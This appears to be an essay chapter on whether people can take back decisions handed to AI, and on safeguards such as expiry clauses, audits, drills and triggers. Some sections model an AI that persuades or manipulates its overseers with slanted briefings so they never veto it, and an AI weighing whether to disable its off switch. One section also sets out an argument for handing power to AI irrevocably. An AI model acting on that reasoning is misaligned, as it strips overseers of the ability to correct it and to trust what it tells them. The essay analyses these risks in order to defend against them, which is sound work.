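### Could an economy become too dependent on AI to withdraw it?

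*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this could happen to whole societies. Companies that don't let AI guide their decisions lose to competitors that do. As automated businesses speed up, people need more AI to keep pace, and they hand over larger decisions. Workers lose the skills they would need to take back control. Eventually the economy can't run without AI, and armed forces can't give it up without losing to rivals that keep it. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it, and no AI has to seize control. The paper compares the result to a power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense disruption.

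This argument describes the billing contract on a much larger scale, with competition added. The city let its staff go because it had no reason to keep them, while a company may be unable to afford to keep its staff when competitors don't keep theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues offer this as a forecast and don't estimate the exit cost or how fast it might rise. The medical studies suggest that at least some skills survive if people keep using them, but a company under competitive pressure may not pay staff to keep practicing.

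One reply is that societies can afford very costly exits and do make them when the harm is large enough. Nuclear reactors supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. By May 2012 every reactor had stopped, and from September 2013 none ran for almost two years. Replacement fuel cost more than 3 trillion yen (over $30 billion) in 2013. In the spring of 2020, governments closed much of their economies to slow the spread of Covid-19, and British output fell by about a fifth in a single quarter.

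The reply is a good objection to the word "irreversible", which Hendrycks and colleagues use for this entanglement. It is weaker against the rest of their argument, because a high exit cost makes people tolerate harm until it is bad enough to make them leave. The city would cancel its contract if the padding reached 3 million a year, but that doesn't help it recover the 2 million it is losing now. Similarly, Japan acted only after three reactors had melted down.

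Both exits also depended on having a fallback. Japan had gas and oil power stations and could buy fuel abroad. In 2020 most workers still knew how to do their jobs when their workplaces reopened. An economy that had dismantled its older methods and stopped training people in them would suffer much greater losses.

A government could reduce the harm by withdrawing one AI system at a time, or by replacing one supplier's system with another's, provided the systems didn't all share the same fault. It could also try to get its rivals to withdraw theirs at the same time, since part of the harm comes from giving an advantage to rivals that keep theirs. When Japan shut down its nuclear reactors, it didn't have to worry that a neighbour would win a war by keeping its own running. Japan still found the shutdown hard to sustain, and it has since restarted more than a dozen reactors.

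## Keeping the right to reclaim decisions handed to AI

Someone who proposes handing important decisions to AI can argue that people could back out later, as Japan did from nuclear power:

1. People will keep the right to take control back.
2. A right that people keep is one they can use.
3. It will stay usable for as long as the AI is in charge.
4. So a handover is safe to try, because people can reverse it if it goes badly.

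A legislature could satisfy the first premise by writing the right into law, but some handovers would be pointless if people kept that right. Suppose the United States and China each expect the other to cheat on an arms agreement, so they let AI systems enforce it. If either government could recall its system next year, the other would have little more reason to trust the agreement than before.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) is a second exception. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He suggests giving AI systems political rights, and expects them eventually to be so numerous that they make nearly all decisions. People could then take power back only if AI voters agreed, which would be much harder than it is for Congress to reclaim power when 34 senators can block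 it.

### Trust and decisions

A handoff can involve trust, decisions or both. In a trust handoff, people put an AI system in a position where it could seriously harm them, and rely on it not to. In a decision handoff, they let it decide, either openly or by approving nearly all of its recommendations.

A programmer who lets an AI write more code than anyone can check has handed over trust, because the AI could have hidden a security flaw in it. A programmer who also stops choosing how the program is organised and accepts whatever the AI suggests has handed over decisions as well. People can hand over trust without decisions, or decisions without much trust. A company whose AI plans the canteen menu has handed over decisions but very little trust. A government whose AI guards its computer networks may have handed over no policy decisions, but the AI could still do enormous damage.

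The second premise can fail after either a trust handoff or a decision handoff, but for different reasons. A system that could do serious harm could probably also resist being switched off, so after a large trust handoff, people can take back power only if the system cooperates. After a decision handoff, a perfectly obedient system would switch off when told to, but the people in charge may not know when to give the order. A board can have the same problem with a chief executive who would leave at once if asked but is taking bigger risks than the directors would, without telling them.

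A promise to keep a human in charge of every important decision therefore covers only half of the problem, because a government could keep that promise and still let AI write, test and guard all its software.

It isn't always clear what counts as a trust handoff. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, and shareholders spend little time watching them, yet it would be odd to say the shareholders have handed over control. The shareholders are fairly safe because thousands of people with different interests would have to agree to sabotage the company. Thousands of copies of one AI system might not have different interests, so it matters whether a government relies on a single system or on several that check one another.

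### A committee with nothing left to object to

Imagine an AI system far more capable than any person, which must obey a human oversight committee. It negotiates a complicated treaty with its Chinese counterpart and brings the treaty to the committee for approval. The members used to object to the system's proposals, but each time it patiently explained why they were mistaken and they came to agree, so their objections had only caused delay. They approve the treaty without objecting.

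The committee is better placed to take back its power than most of the principals discussed so far, because the system would stop if the committee said no. But it fails the first of the five requirements, which is noticing that it has a reason to revoke. The members can spot a blunder on their own, such as a clause that gives away Alaska. For anything subtler, they need the system to explain the treaty, and its explanations always favor approval.

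The committee's past defeats in arguments with the AI system are weaker evidence that the system is right than they seem, especially if the system is very persuasive. Suppose it has answered 50 objections and convinced the committee every time. A system that was always right might well do this. If a system that was always wrong could convince the members 95% of the time, it would win all 50 arguments about 8% of the time, so the record would be good evidence that the committee's system is usually right. But if it could convince them 99% of the time, it would win all 50 about 60% of the time, and the record would be very weak evidence.

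The committee could influence the treaty through anticipated reaction, without vetoing anything, because the system may leave out whatever the members would refuse. The council had this kind of influence over the parks director when a veto would have done the council no harm. But the committee would have this influence only if there are terms the members would still refuse after hearing the system's case for them.

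So the committee can veto obvious mistakes and proposals that its members would reject whatever anyone told them. Whether that is enough depends on how often members would recognize a serious mistake just after hearing it defended.

### Would the right stay usable?

An AI put in charge only to get through an emergency, such as a race between rival laboratories, might hand the decisions back itself once the emergency was over. That possibility is a good reason to keep parliaments and ministries in the meantime. But people would be depending on the AI's willingness to give up control, so in Barry's terms they would be lucky rather than powerful.

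Keeping the institutions wouldn't be enough either, because a ministry can continue to exist after its staff can no longer run anything. During a handoff, people would probably answer the AI's questions about what they value and review its proposals. Judging someone else's plan is different from working out the options, choosing between them under pressure and carrying one through. People also tend to hand over the hardest decisions first, and officials developed their judgement by making those decisions. Reviewing proposals might therefore leave people no better prepared to take over than Bainbridge's operators were.

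In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over society even if they kept all their knowledge and skills. This could happen without any AI planning it or anyone deciding to hand over power. States, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work, a government can raise revenue from automated companies and has less reason to fear a strike or a tax revolt. Each loss of influence makes the next more likely, since companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying for laws that suit them. People might still vote, but they would have much less leverage to make governments respect the result.

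Hendrycks and colleagues worry that the losses from withdrawing AI would be too great. Kulveit and colleagues add that the institutions that would have to order the withdrawal might no longer give much weight to whether people wanted it.

Oil states are a rough comparison. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their taxpayers, and many of them are unaccountable, although political scientists dispute how far oil is the cause. Norway found large oil fields in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. This suggests that people can keep control of a government that no longer needs their money. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff its offices, police and army, and after a full handoff to AI, a government might not need people for those jobs.

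Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue in *Claude's Constitution* that people who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, so enough refusals could stop them. AI could do that work instead. The document, which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If the training succeeds, Claude's refusals would restore some of the protection lost when AI replaces soldiers and officials.

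### The off-switch game

An AI system might also have its own reasons to leave people in control. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an AI that aims to give a particular human what they want but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose an AI estimates that an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always knows whether the action is good, letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The AI therefore has no reason to disable its off switch.

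Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. The good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − p and the bad one with probability p, so deferring is worth 6(1 − p) − 4p, or 6 − 10p. This is more than 2 only if p is below 0.4. Someone who errs 10% of the time is therefore worth consulting, since deferring yields 5, but someone who errs 45% of the time isn't, since it yields only 1.5.

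The AI's confidence matters as much as the human's skill:

| AI's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring, human errs 5% of the time | Human errs 20% | Human errs 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |

In this example, the AI does better by deferring whenever the human is less likely than the AI to be wrong. A more capable AI is usually less likely to be wrong, and people who have stopped practising are more likely to be wrong, so both changes could weaken the third premise at the same time.

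The oversight committee is a special case because it makes only one kind of error. It approves everything, good or bad, so deferring to it is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as acting at once. The AI therefore neither gains nor loses by getting rid of such a committee.

These results depend on the AI having the same goal as the human. If it has learned a different goal, it has no reason to value the human's corrections.

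### A benevolent AI that manages its overseers

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) assumes that the AI is certain of its goal and doesn't expect being overruled to teach it anything about that goal or correct its mistakes. The AI therefore sees being overruled only as a risk. If overseers intervene with probability v, and an intervention reduces the AI's success by L on average, their veto lowers its expected success by v × L. This is the off-switch game with the AI's probability set to 100%, where deferring to a human who errs with probability p lowers its expected payoff by 10p.

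Clark divides the power of a veto into the capacity to intervene (a switch exists and somebody can throw it) and the propensity to do so. An AI that cares about human welfare won't harm the public to protect its plans, since that would defeat its own goal. But it can make its overseers less inclined to intervene, for example by influencing what they believe or by making itself indispensable, so that they still have the veto but never use it.

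A benevolent goal may not prevent this. Suppose an AI runs the health service of a country with 10 million people and aims to maximise their total welfare, with each person's welfare counted as 1. A hundred officials can overrule it. There is a 10% chance that they will cancel a programme that would add 500,000 to the total because they fear lawsuits, so their veto lowers the expected total by 50,000. The AI could remove that risk with slanted briefings. Even if losing their independence reduced the officials' welfare to zero, the total would fall by only 100.

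Clark's general result is that the goal itself deters manipulation only if the share of the population holding the veto is at least as large as the share of the goal that manipulation would recover. Here 50,000 is 0.5% of the total, so at least 50,000 people would have to hold the veto.

The calculation assumes that the AI adds up welfare across people and that manipulation harms only the officials. The answer can change if living under an unaccountable system makes everyone slightly worse off. A loss of 0.01 for each of 10 million people totals 100,000, twice what the AI would gain from manipulation. Manipulation also takes effort and might be discovered. If these drawbacks were equivalent to a loss of 10,000, manipulation would stop being worthwhile once the chance of cancellation fell below 2%. Clark therefore expects that a well-behaved AI will simply comply if its overseers seldom intervene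 without good reason.

Clark admits that researchers dispute how common systems this certain would be, and that the argument identifies an incentive without predicting its strength. But the argument adds a second explanation for the committee's silence. The members may have stopped objecting because the AI is always right, or because it has learned which explanations make them stop, and the minutes of their meetings would look the same either way.

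A developer could respond by training the AI to follow a rule against undermining its overseers' independence, whatever it might gain by breaking the rule. Askell and colleagues attempt something like this by asking Claude not to deceive or manipulate those who legitimately oversee it, and not to undermine their ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". They want Claude to value this for its own sake, whether or not it accepts their arguments. Because such a rule doesn't depend on the AI being unsure of itself, it could hold as the AI grows more confident, unlike the incentive in the off-switch game. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their training is imperfect and that Claude may not turn out as they hope.

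### Is a trial safe?

Even if the first three premises were true, people could still regret a trial. Taking decisions back stops the AI from making new ones, but it doesn't cancel a treaty that another country has already relied on. A trial is safe only if people can bear any harm it does before they end it.

Bentham's Bulldog would start by giving AI lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and have people consult AI on high-stakes decisions before handing over the rest. This would reveal incompetence, but it is less useful for finding out whether an AI will still behave well when nobody can remove it. Like the parks director, it might be modest only while people can easily veto its decisions. Bentham's Bulldog partly answers this concern by asking for evidence that AI behaves well in important situations where it could misbehave, or for research that reveals its motives directly. The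 first kind of evidence is hard to get safely, because an AI that really can misbehave in an important situation can also do serious damage.

### Should people keep the right at all?

Askell and colleagues defend human oversight by comparing four cases. If an AI accepts correction, little is lost when its values are good, and a disaster may be prevented when they are bad. If it doesn't accept correction, it might still turn out well when its values are good, but only by luck, and the result could be catastrophic when they are bad. For example, if accepting correction does 1 unit of harm when the AI's values are good and prevents 1,000 units when they are bad, it is worthwhile if the chance of bad values exceeds about 0.1%.

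Anthropic plans to give AI more independence as trust grows. But it sees granting AI irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution, and wants to avoid it for now wherever possible. Speaking for himself in a talk at Yale Law School, Joe Carlsmith, a lead author of Claude's constitution, said Claude's first priority includes not undermining Anthropic's legitimate decisions to revoke Claude's power, whether by shutting it down, withdrawing it or training a replacement (Carlsmith, 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*).

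Bentham's Bulldog rejects the assumption that little is lost by keeping humans in control when an AI's values are good. He expects well-built AI to become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people, and thinks humans left in charge could waste most of the future's potential or mistreat vast numbers of conscious digital minds. If the loss from those mistakes is also 1,000, keeping people in control is worthwhile only when the chance of bad values is above 50%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how badly people would use their power, not only about how far AI can be trusted.

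He compares a human veto over a superior AI to letting a novice veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion. The comparison is a good argument against a committee that reviews every decision, but a weaker one against a reserve power. A novice who could only replace Carlsen, and would do so only after discovering that someone had bribed him to lose, would rarely interfere and might save the game. Chess players also agree on what counts as winning, while people and an AI might disagree about the aim.

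Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people would ignore an AI's best moral advice. They readily correct the errors they don't mind correcting, so the remaining errors are the ones they least want to hear about. He gives the suffering of wild animals as a possible example. If he is right, people would reclaim power just when the AI's advice was important. But they would also reclaim it if the AI had gone wrong and begun recommending something monstrous. The two cases could feel much the same to them.

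One response would be to give up the right in advance. Forethought's notes for a podcast with Adelstein describe this as tying ourselves to the mast, after Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it. Adelstein's essay is more cautious. If a handoff happens early, he wants a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, by which people could retake control, and AI systems that are wary of making any values permanent. People handing over power might also lack Odysseus's advantages, since he knew roughly when the danger would pass and could count on the sailors to untie him afterwards.

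Even so, people could take power back unwisely. Suppose an AI that dispatches ambulances reduces avoidable deaths from 100 a year to 60, but 12 of those 60 deaths happen on one night when it fails. The public demands human dispatchers again, and the minister agrees. About 40 more people then die each year, even though the right to revoke worked as intended.

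## What keeps a reserve power credible

A reserve power restrains a delegate only if the delegate expects the principal to use it. When the minister brought back human dispatchers, other suppliers learned that this government would cancel a contract even at great cost.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling studied threats that would hurt both the person making them and the target. Such a threat fails unless the person making it can show that carrying it out will be in their own interest when the time comes. Because nobody has to carry out a threat that works, Schelling considered a threat too large only if its size made it hard to believe, like a prison sentence for overtime parking. A city that would lose 40 million by cancelling a contract has this problem if cancellation is its only answer to a padded invoice.

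People can change their own incentives in advance. In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows this and holds out for more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the commitment holds only if the third party refuses to negotiate, because the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet.

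### Expiry clauses

An expiry clause ends a delegation on a set date unless the principal renews it. The delegate then needs the principal's agreement to continue, whereas an open-ended delegation continues until the principal organises a decision to stop it. An expiry clause also avoids the retrieval problem, because the power lapses if Congress passes no law, and the president then has no bill to veto.

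In March 1689 a regiment loyal to the deposed James II mutinied at Ipswich. Parliament responded with a Mutiny Act that let courts martial punish mutiny and desertion. The Act lasted only about seven months, and Parliament then renewed it, usually for a year at a time. Without the Act, officers in peacetime had no special legal power to punish a deserter, so a king who wanted a disciplined army had to keep calling Parliament.

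The clause was weaker than it looks. Parliament let the Act lapse in 1698 and passed no new one for nearly four years, yet the army survived. Parliament instead reduced the army by agreeing to only 7,000 soldiers in England, and William III had to send his Dutch Guards home. Soldiers could apparently serve for years without a Mutiny Act as long as they were paid.

An expiry clause does little to limit a delegate that can renew its own power. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Presidents have continued Carter's Iran emergency this way since 1979.

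A delegate may also take over the body that votes on renewal. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, the German parliament, until 1 April 1937. The Reichstag renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939, but by then the Nazis had banned every other party and chosen all the deputies. When the second extension was about to end in May 1943, Hitler prolonged his powers by decree. The four-year limit gave no protection because, long before it expired, the government had removed everyone who might have refused to renew the Act.

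Section 122 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which Trump used after losing in the Supreme Court, had neither of these defects. Only Congress could extend the tariffs, and it was free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) explains that the law's limits of 15% and 150 days resemble the terms of President Nixon's 1971 surcharge, which was 10% and lasted 127 days. No president had used the section before February 2026. By April the administration was planning to use the 150 days for the investigations it needed to impose tariffs under other laws.

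In mid-July, Wiseman (2026) thought Congress was unlikely to extend the tariffs because an election was coming and voters were unhappy about the cost of living (*Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*). They expired on 24 July. The same day, new tariffs of 10% to 12.5% took effect on imports from 60 trading partners, which supply 99% of American imports, although oil, gas and some other goods were exempt. The president imposed them under section 301 of the same Act, on the grounds that these partners didn't properly enforce bans on goods made with forced labour. Richard Neal, a senior House Democrat, called this justification "too convenient to be taken seriously" (ABC News, *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*, 2026). Section 301 tariffs can last four years, or longer if an American industry that benefits from them asks for them to continue.

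Because of the deadline, the administration had to investigate and publish reasons, and an official told reporters that some countries had tightened their enforcement and earned lower rates. Opponents also had a new decision to challenge, and four small businesses and 25 states sued (Knauth, *US trade court probes Trump's 'forced labor' tariffs*, 2026). But litigation can easily outlast a short delegation. A trade court ruled the section 122 tariffs illegal in May by two votes to one, but they ran for their full term because an appeals court let the government keep collecting them (ABC News, *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now*, 2026). The section 301 tariffs were still in force after the November elections. Democrats lacked the two-thirds they would need to override a veto (Mann, *Can a Democratic Congress Limit Trump's Tariffs?*, 2026).

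Congress had put a time limit on one legal route to tariffs but left others open. A stronger clause would bar the president from imposing similar tariffs under any law for, say, a year after the first ones expired. Congress could have written that in 1974, but adding it now would face the retrieval problem.

### Sanctions small enough to use

If Congress dislikes a federal agency's rule, it could cut the agency's budget or repeal its powers, but it would also lose the agency's other work. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel only the rule, so Congress gives up little by using this power. For 60 legislative days after receiving a rule, Congress can use a fast procedure to pass a resolution of disapproval, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. If the president signs the resolution, the rule is void and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same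 form".

Congress cancelled one rule under the Act in 2001 and no others until 2017. The power still worked the first time Congress tried it again, and its use soon became routine. Congress cancelled 16 rules during Trump's first term, 3 in 2021 and 22 in 2025.

Congress has had much less success against a president who wants to keep a rule. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 17 resolutions that presidents vetoed, 11 of them by Joe Biden. The Act has mostly let a new Congress and a new president cancel the previous administration's rules. An agency could protect a rule by finishing it early enough for the 60 days to run out before the election.

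Congress has since found a way round that defence. Agencies don't usually send Congress documents they don't regard as rules, so the 60 days never begin for those documents. If Congress's audit office decides that such a document is a rule, the period starts then, even years later. In 2025 Congress used this method to cancel four plans for managing federal land. In April 2026 both chambers voted to overturn a ban on mining in a Minnesota forest more than three years after the ban was imposed, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

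*The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) describes a case that went further. Congress cancelled three decisions letting California set its own vehicle emission standards, although the audit office and the Senate's adviser on procedure had both concluded that the Act didn't cover them. A sanction that takes the principal little effort can do a lot of harm to everyone else. Each land plan had taken years of consultation with tribes, local governments and industry, and people will put less work into the next one if Congress may cancel it at any time.

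Agencies can also respond to a cancellation by issuing a slightly different rule. In 2017 Congress cancelled a broad Federal Communications Commission order on customers' privacy. In 2024 the commission issued a narrower order on reporting data breaches, which the old order had also covered. An appeals court allowed this in 2025 because it compared the two orders as wholes. The dissenting judge thought that agencies could now evade the Congressional Review Act by making minor technical changes. That danger seems real, but the opposite reading could stop an agency from reissuing even an uncontroversial part of a long rule.

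### Information from other people

A principal that hears about the delegate's work only from the delegate will probably notice trouble late. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two other ways for a legislature to monitor an agency. In a "police patrol", the legislature inspects a sample of the agency's work on its own initiative. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine the agency's decisions, complain and go to court, and it steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, because legislators on patrol spend much of their time on work that nobody objects to, while the people who raise alarms supply much of the time and money needed to find problems.

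Complaints are of little use if they go to the organisation at fault. From 1999 British post offices used accounting software called Horizon, which sometimes showed money missing when none was. Many people who ran local branches phoned the helpline, where staff told them that nobody else had the problem. The Post Office investigated the supposed losses itself and prosecuted many of the branch operators. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to the software. The government owned the Post Office, but ministers who received complaints relied on the Post Office to tell them whether the system worked. In 2019 a judge ruled that Horizon had been unreliable.

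Patrols can find errors that no victim would report, such as a benefit payment that is slightly too low. But they need inspectors whom the delegate can't easily remove. Inspectors general audit US federal agencies from inside. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

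### Rehearsal and a working substitute

Suppose a backup system has a 2% chance of developing a hidden fault in any month. If nobody tests it for five years, the chance that it still works is 0.98^60, or about 30%. If faults are repaired promptly once found, yearly tests keep that chance above 78%, and monthly tests keep it at 98% or more.

In January 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted its main database. GitLab had five methods of copying or backing up its data, and none was working reliably. Its regular backups had been failing for some time, and its mail system had rejected the warning messages. It recovered most of the data only because an engineer had made a copy for another purpose about six hours earlier. If the staff had tried to restore a backup the week before, they would have discovered the fault with very little effort.

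Governments also find faults by rehearsing, though they don't always fix them. In 2016 Britain ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Much of the work it recommended was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived.

A test can also be too easy. American hospitals have to run their emergency generators every month, but a run in a dry basement doesn't show whether they will work during a flood. When Hurricane Sandy struck New York in October 2012, flooding disabled basement equipment that the generators at NYU Langone hospital depended on. Staff evacuated about 300 patients, carrying many of them down dark staircases.

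### People who will give the order, and people who will obey it

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the assembly's 300 members demands it. Members climbed fences to get in, and their staff blocked corridors with furniture. At about one in the morning, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end it. The soldiers withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law before dawn.

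Most of those members belonged to the opposition and owed Yoon nothing. The soldiers were under his command, and commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag people out, but the soldiers didn't remove the members by force. If they had kept 40 more members away, the vote would have failed by one.

President Nixon's officials could not protect Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating him, by refusing to dismiss him, because Nixon could keep asking until someone agreed. In October 1973 the attorney general and the deputy attorney general both refused and left office, but the next official in line dismissed Cox. Nixon gained little, because public anger forced him to accept another prosecutor.

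Schelling suggested assigning a threat to an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying it out and who would not suffer the other consequences. An outside auditor with the power to suspend a contract might be such an agent. The delegate would then have a reason to win over the auditor, as the seller had with the third party to the bet. Schelling noted that employers can make watchmen harder to bribe or threaten by rotating them or assigning them in random pairs, and a principal could do the same with auditors. An agent who doesn't suffer the consequences may also act too readily. For example, an auditor who wanted to look tough might leave a city without a good supplier.

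### Automatic triggers

Schelling gives the time lock on a bank vault as an example of gaining safety by giving up control. A manager who can't open the vault before morning has no reason to fear a robber's threats at night. An automatic trigger, such as a rule that suspends a system when its error rate passes a limit, works similarly. The delegate can't talk anyone out of using it, and nobody has to call a meeting.

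A rule for when to use a reserve power may cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell by 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell by 7%. The rule closed the market on the first day of trading and again three days later, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. Traders had apparently rushed to sell before each limit because they feared being unable to sell afterwards. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. American exchanges, which have limits of 7%, 13% and 20%, halted trading four times in March 2020, but prices never fell far enough to reach the second limit. China's two limits were probably too close together to give traders much chance to calm down after the first halt.

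A trigger may also fail to activate when it should. In 2003 the driver of a train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack. The train had a pedal that should have applied the brakes when he stopped pressing it correctly, but the weight of his legs seems to have held it in place. The train derailed, killing seven people.

Guarding against false alarms usually delays the response to real ones. Suppose a city checks a system every working day and suspends it after a bad result. If a healthy system has a 1% chance of a bad result each day, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one needless suspension over 250 working days is about 92%. Waiting for two bad results in a row lowers that chance to about 2.5%, but it also leaves a faulty system running for at least one more day.

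### Matching safeguards to weaknesses

No single safeguard covers all five requirements of practical capacity, and one safeguard can be useless without another. An expiry date, for example, doesn't help a principal that has no substitute for its delegate, because the principal will have to renew the delegation when that date comes.

| Safeguard | What it helps the principal do | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
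| Expiry clause | Decide, by making refusal the default | Time spent on renewals; the delegate avoids long projects |
| Small sanctions | Decide, and manage without what it cancels | The delegate takes less initiative; others lose work they relied on |
| Patrols and alarms | Notice a reason to revoke | Inspectors' pay; time spent on weak complaints |
| Rehearsal and a substitute | Manage without the delegate; act in time | Paying for two ways of doing the same work |
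| Independent trigger and executors | Decide and be obeyed | More people who can make mistakes or block each other |
| Automatic trigger | Decide and act in time | Needless stoppages |

Small sanctions have the least obvious drawback. As in the garden-centre example, a manager who expects the owner to overrule him searches less. The principal can limit this by saying in advance what it will punish, so that the delegate doesn't have to fear every disagreement.

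### A city benefits office

Suppose a city pays benefits to 24,000 households. Its 120 caseworkers handle 1,200 new claims and changes a month and regularly review everyone else. The city decides to let an AI system run the office for five years. The caseworkers cost 7.2 million a year and the system costs 2.2 million, so the city expects to save 5 million a year.

As a cheap precaution, the city treasurer can save a monthly list of who received what on a computer the system can't reach. If the city has to switch the system off, its bank can pay everyone what they received last month. Some households will get too much and others too little, but the office closing won't cause anyone to miss the rent. Caseworkers can then suspend the reviews and each handle 40 new claims and changes a month instead of 10, so the city needs 30 caseworkers to start within days.

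It keeps 12 people and replaces any who leave. They decide a random tenth of the new claims and changes before seeing what the system would have decided. This keeps them in practice and provides a regular check on the system. If the system's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, its errors in three months of their cases should rise from about 7 to 18, which a careful manager would notice.

The city also pays 40 former caseworkers to be available at a week's notice. It expects to lose eight of them a year as they retire or move away.

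| End of year | Current caseworkers | Former caseworkers still available | Extra people the city must have trained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 32 | 0 | 44 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 0 | 36 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 30 |

The city could train nobody for two years and still have enough caseworkers, so the training budget will look easy to cut. By the end of the fifth year without training, the city would have 12 caseworkers instead of 30.

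Having enough people isn't sufficient. In every year the treasurer must be able to stop the system's payments without asking the supplier, and the bank must follow the treasurer's instructions rather than the system's. Claimants must be able to complain to someone outside the benefits office. The city must also switch the system off for a week without warning, pay everyone from the list, and repair whatever goes wrong before the next drill. Other conditions depend on the year:

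- In year one, the city must measure how many mistakes its caseworkers made before most of them leave. Otherwise it won't know whether the system is better or worse.
- In year two, people who didn't write the manual procedures must be able to follow them, because their authors may soon be gone.
- In year three, the first new trainees must be deciding real claims, and the old software must still run without help from the AI system.
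- In year four, the council must decide whether to renew. It needs most of a year to hire and train a full staff or bring in another supplier.
- In year five, whoever will take over must already be handling a growing share of the claims.

If the council waits until the last month of year five to decide, its 30 people can keep payments going for a while, but they can't run the office permanently. The supplier will know this and can ask for a much higher price.

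The 12 caseworkers cost 720,000 a year. If the retainers, training, drills and outside complaints service cost another 580,000, the total is 1.3 million, or about a quarter of what the city hoped to save. The safeguards also slow improvements. If the system proposes simpler rules for calculating housing support, the city has to teach them to everyone on its reserve list and update the old software before adopting them, so it will probably turn down some small changes.

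A false alarm from an automatic trigger would do unusually little harm here. If the system's total payments differ from last month's by more than 5%, the bank could pay last month's amounts until someone has looked into it, which would delay some changes by a few days. But this trigger would miss a system that wrongly cut payments to some households and overpaid others by the same total, so the city would still need the caseworkers' random checks.
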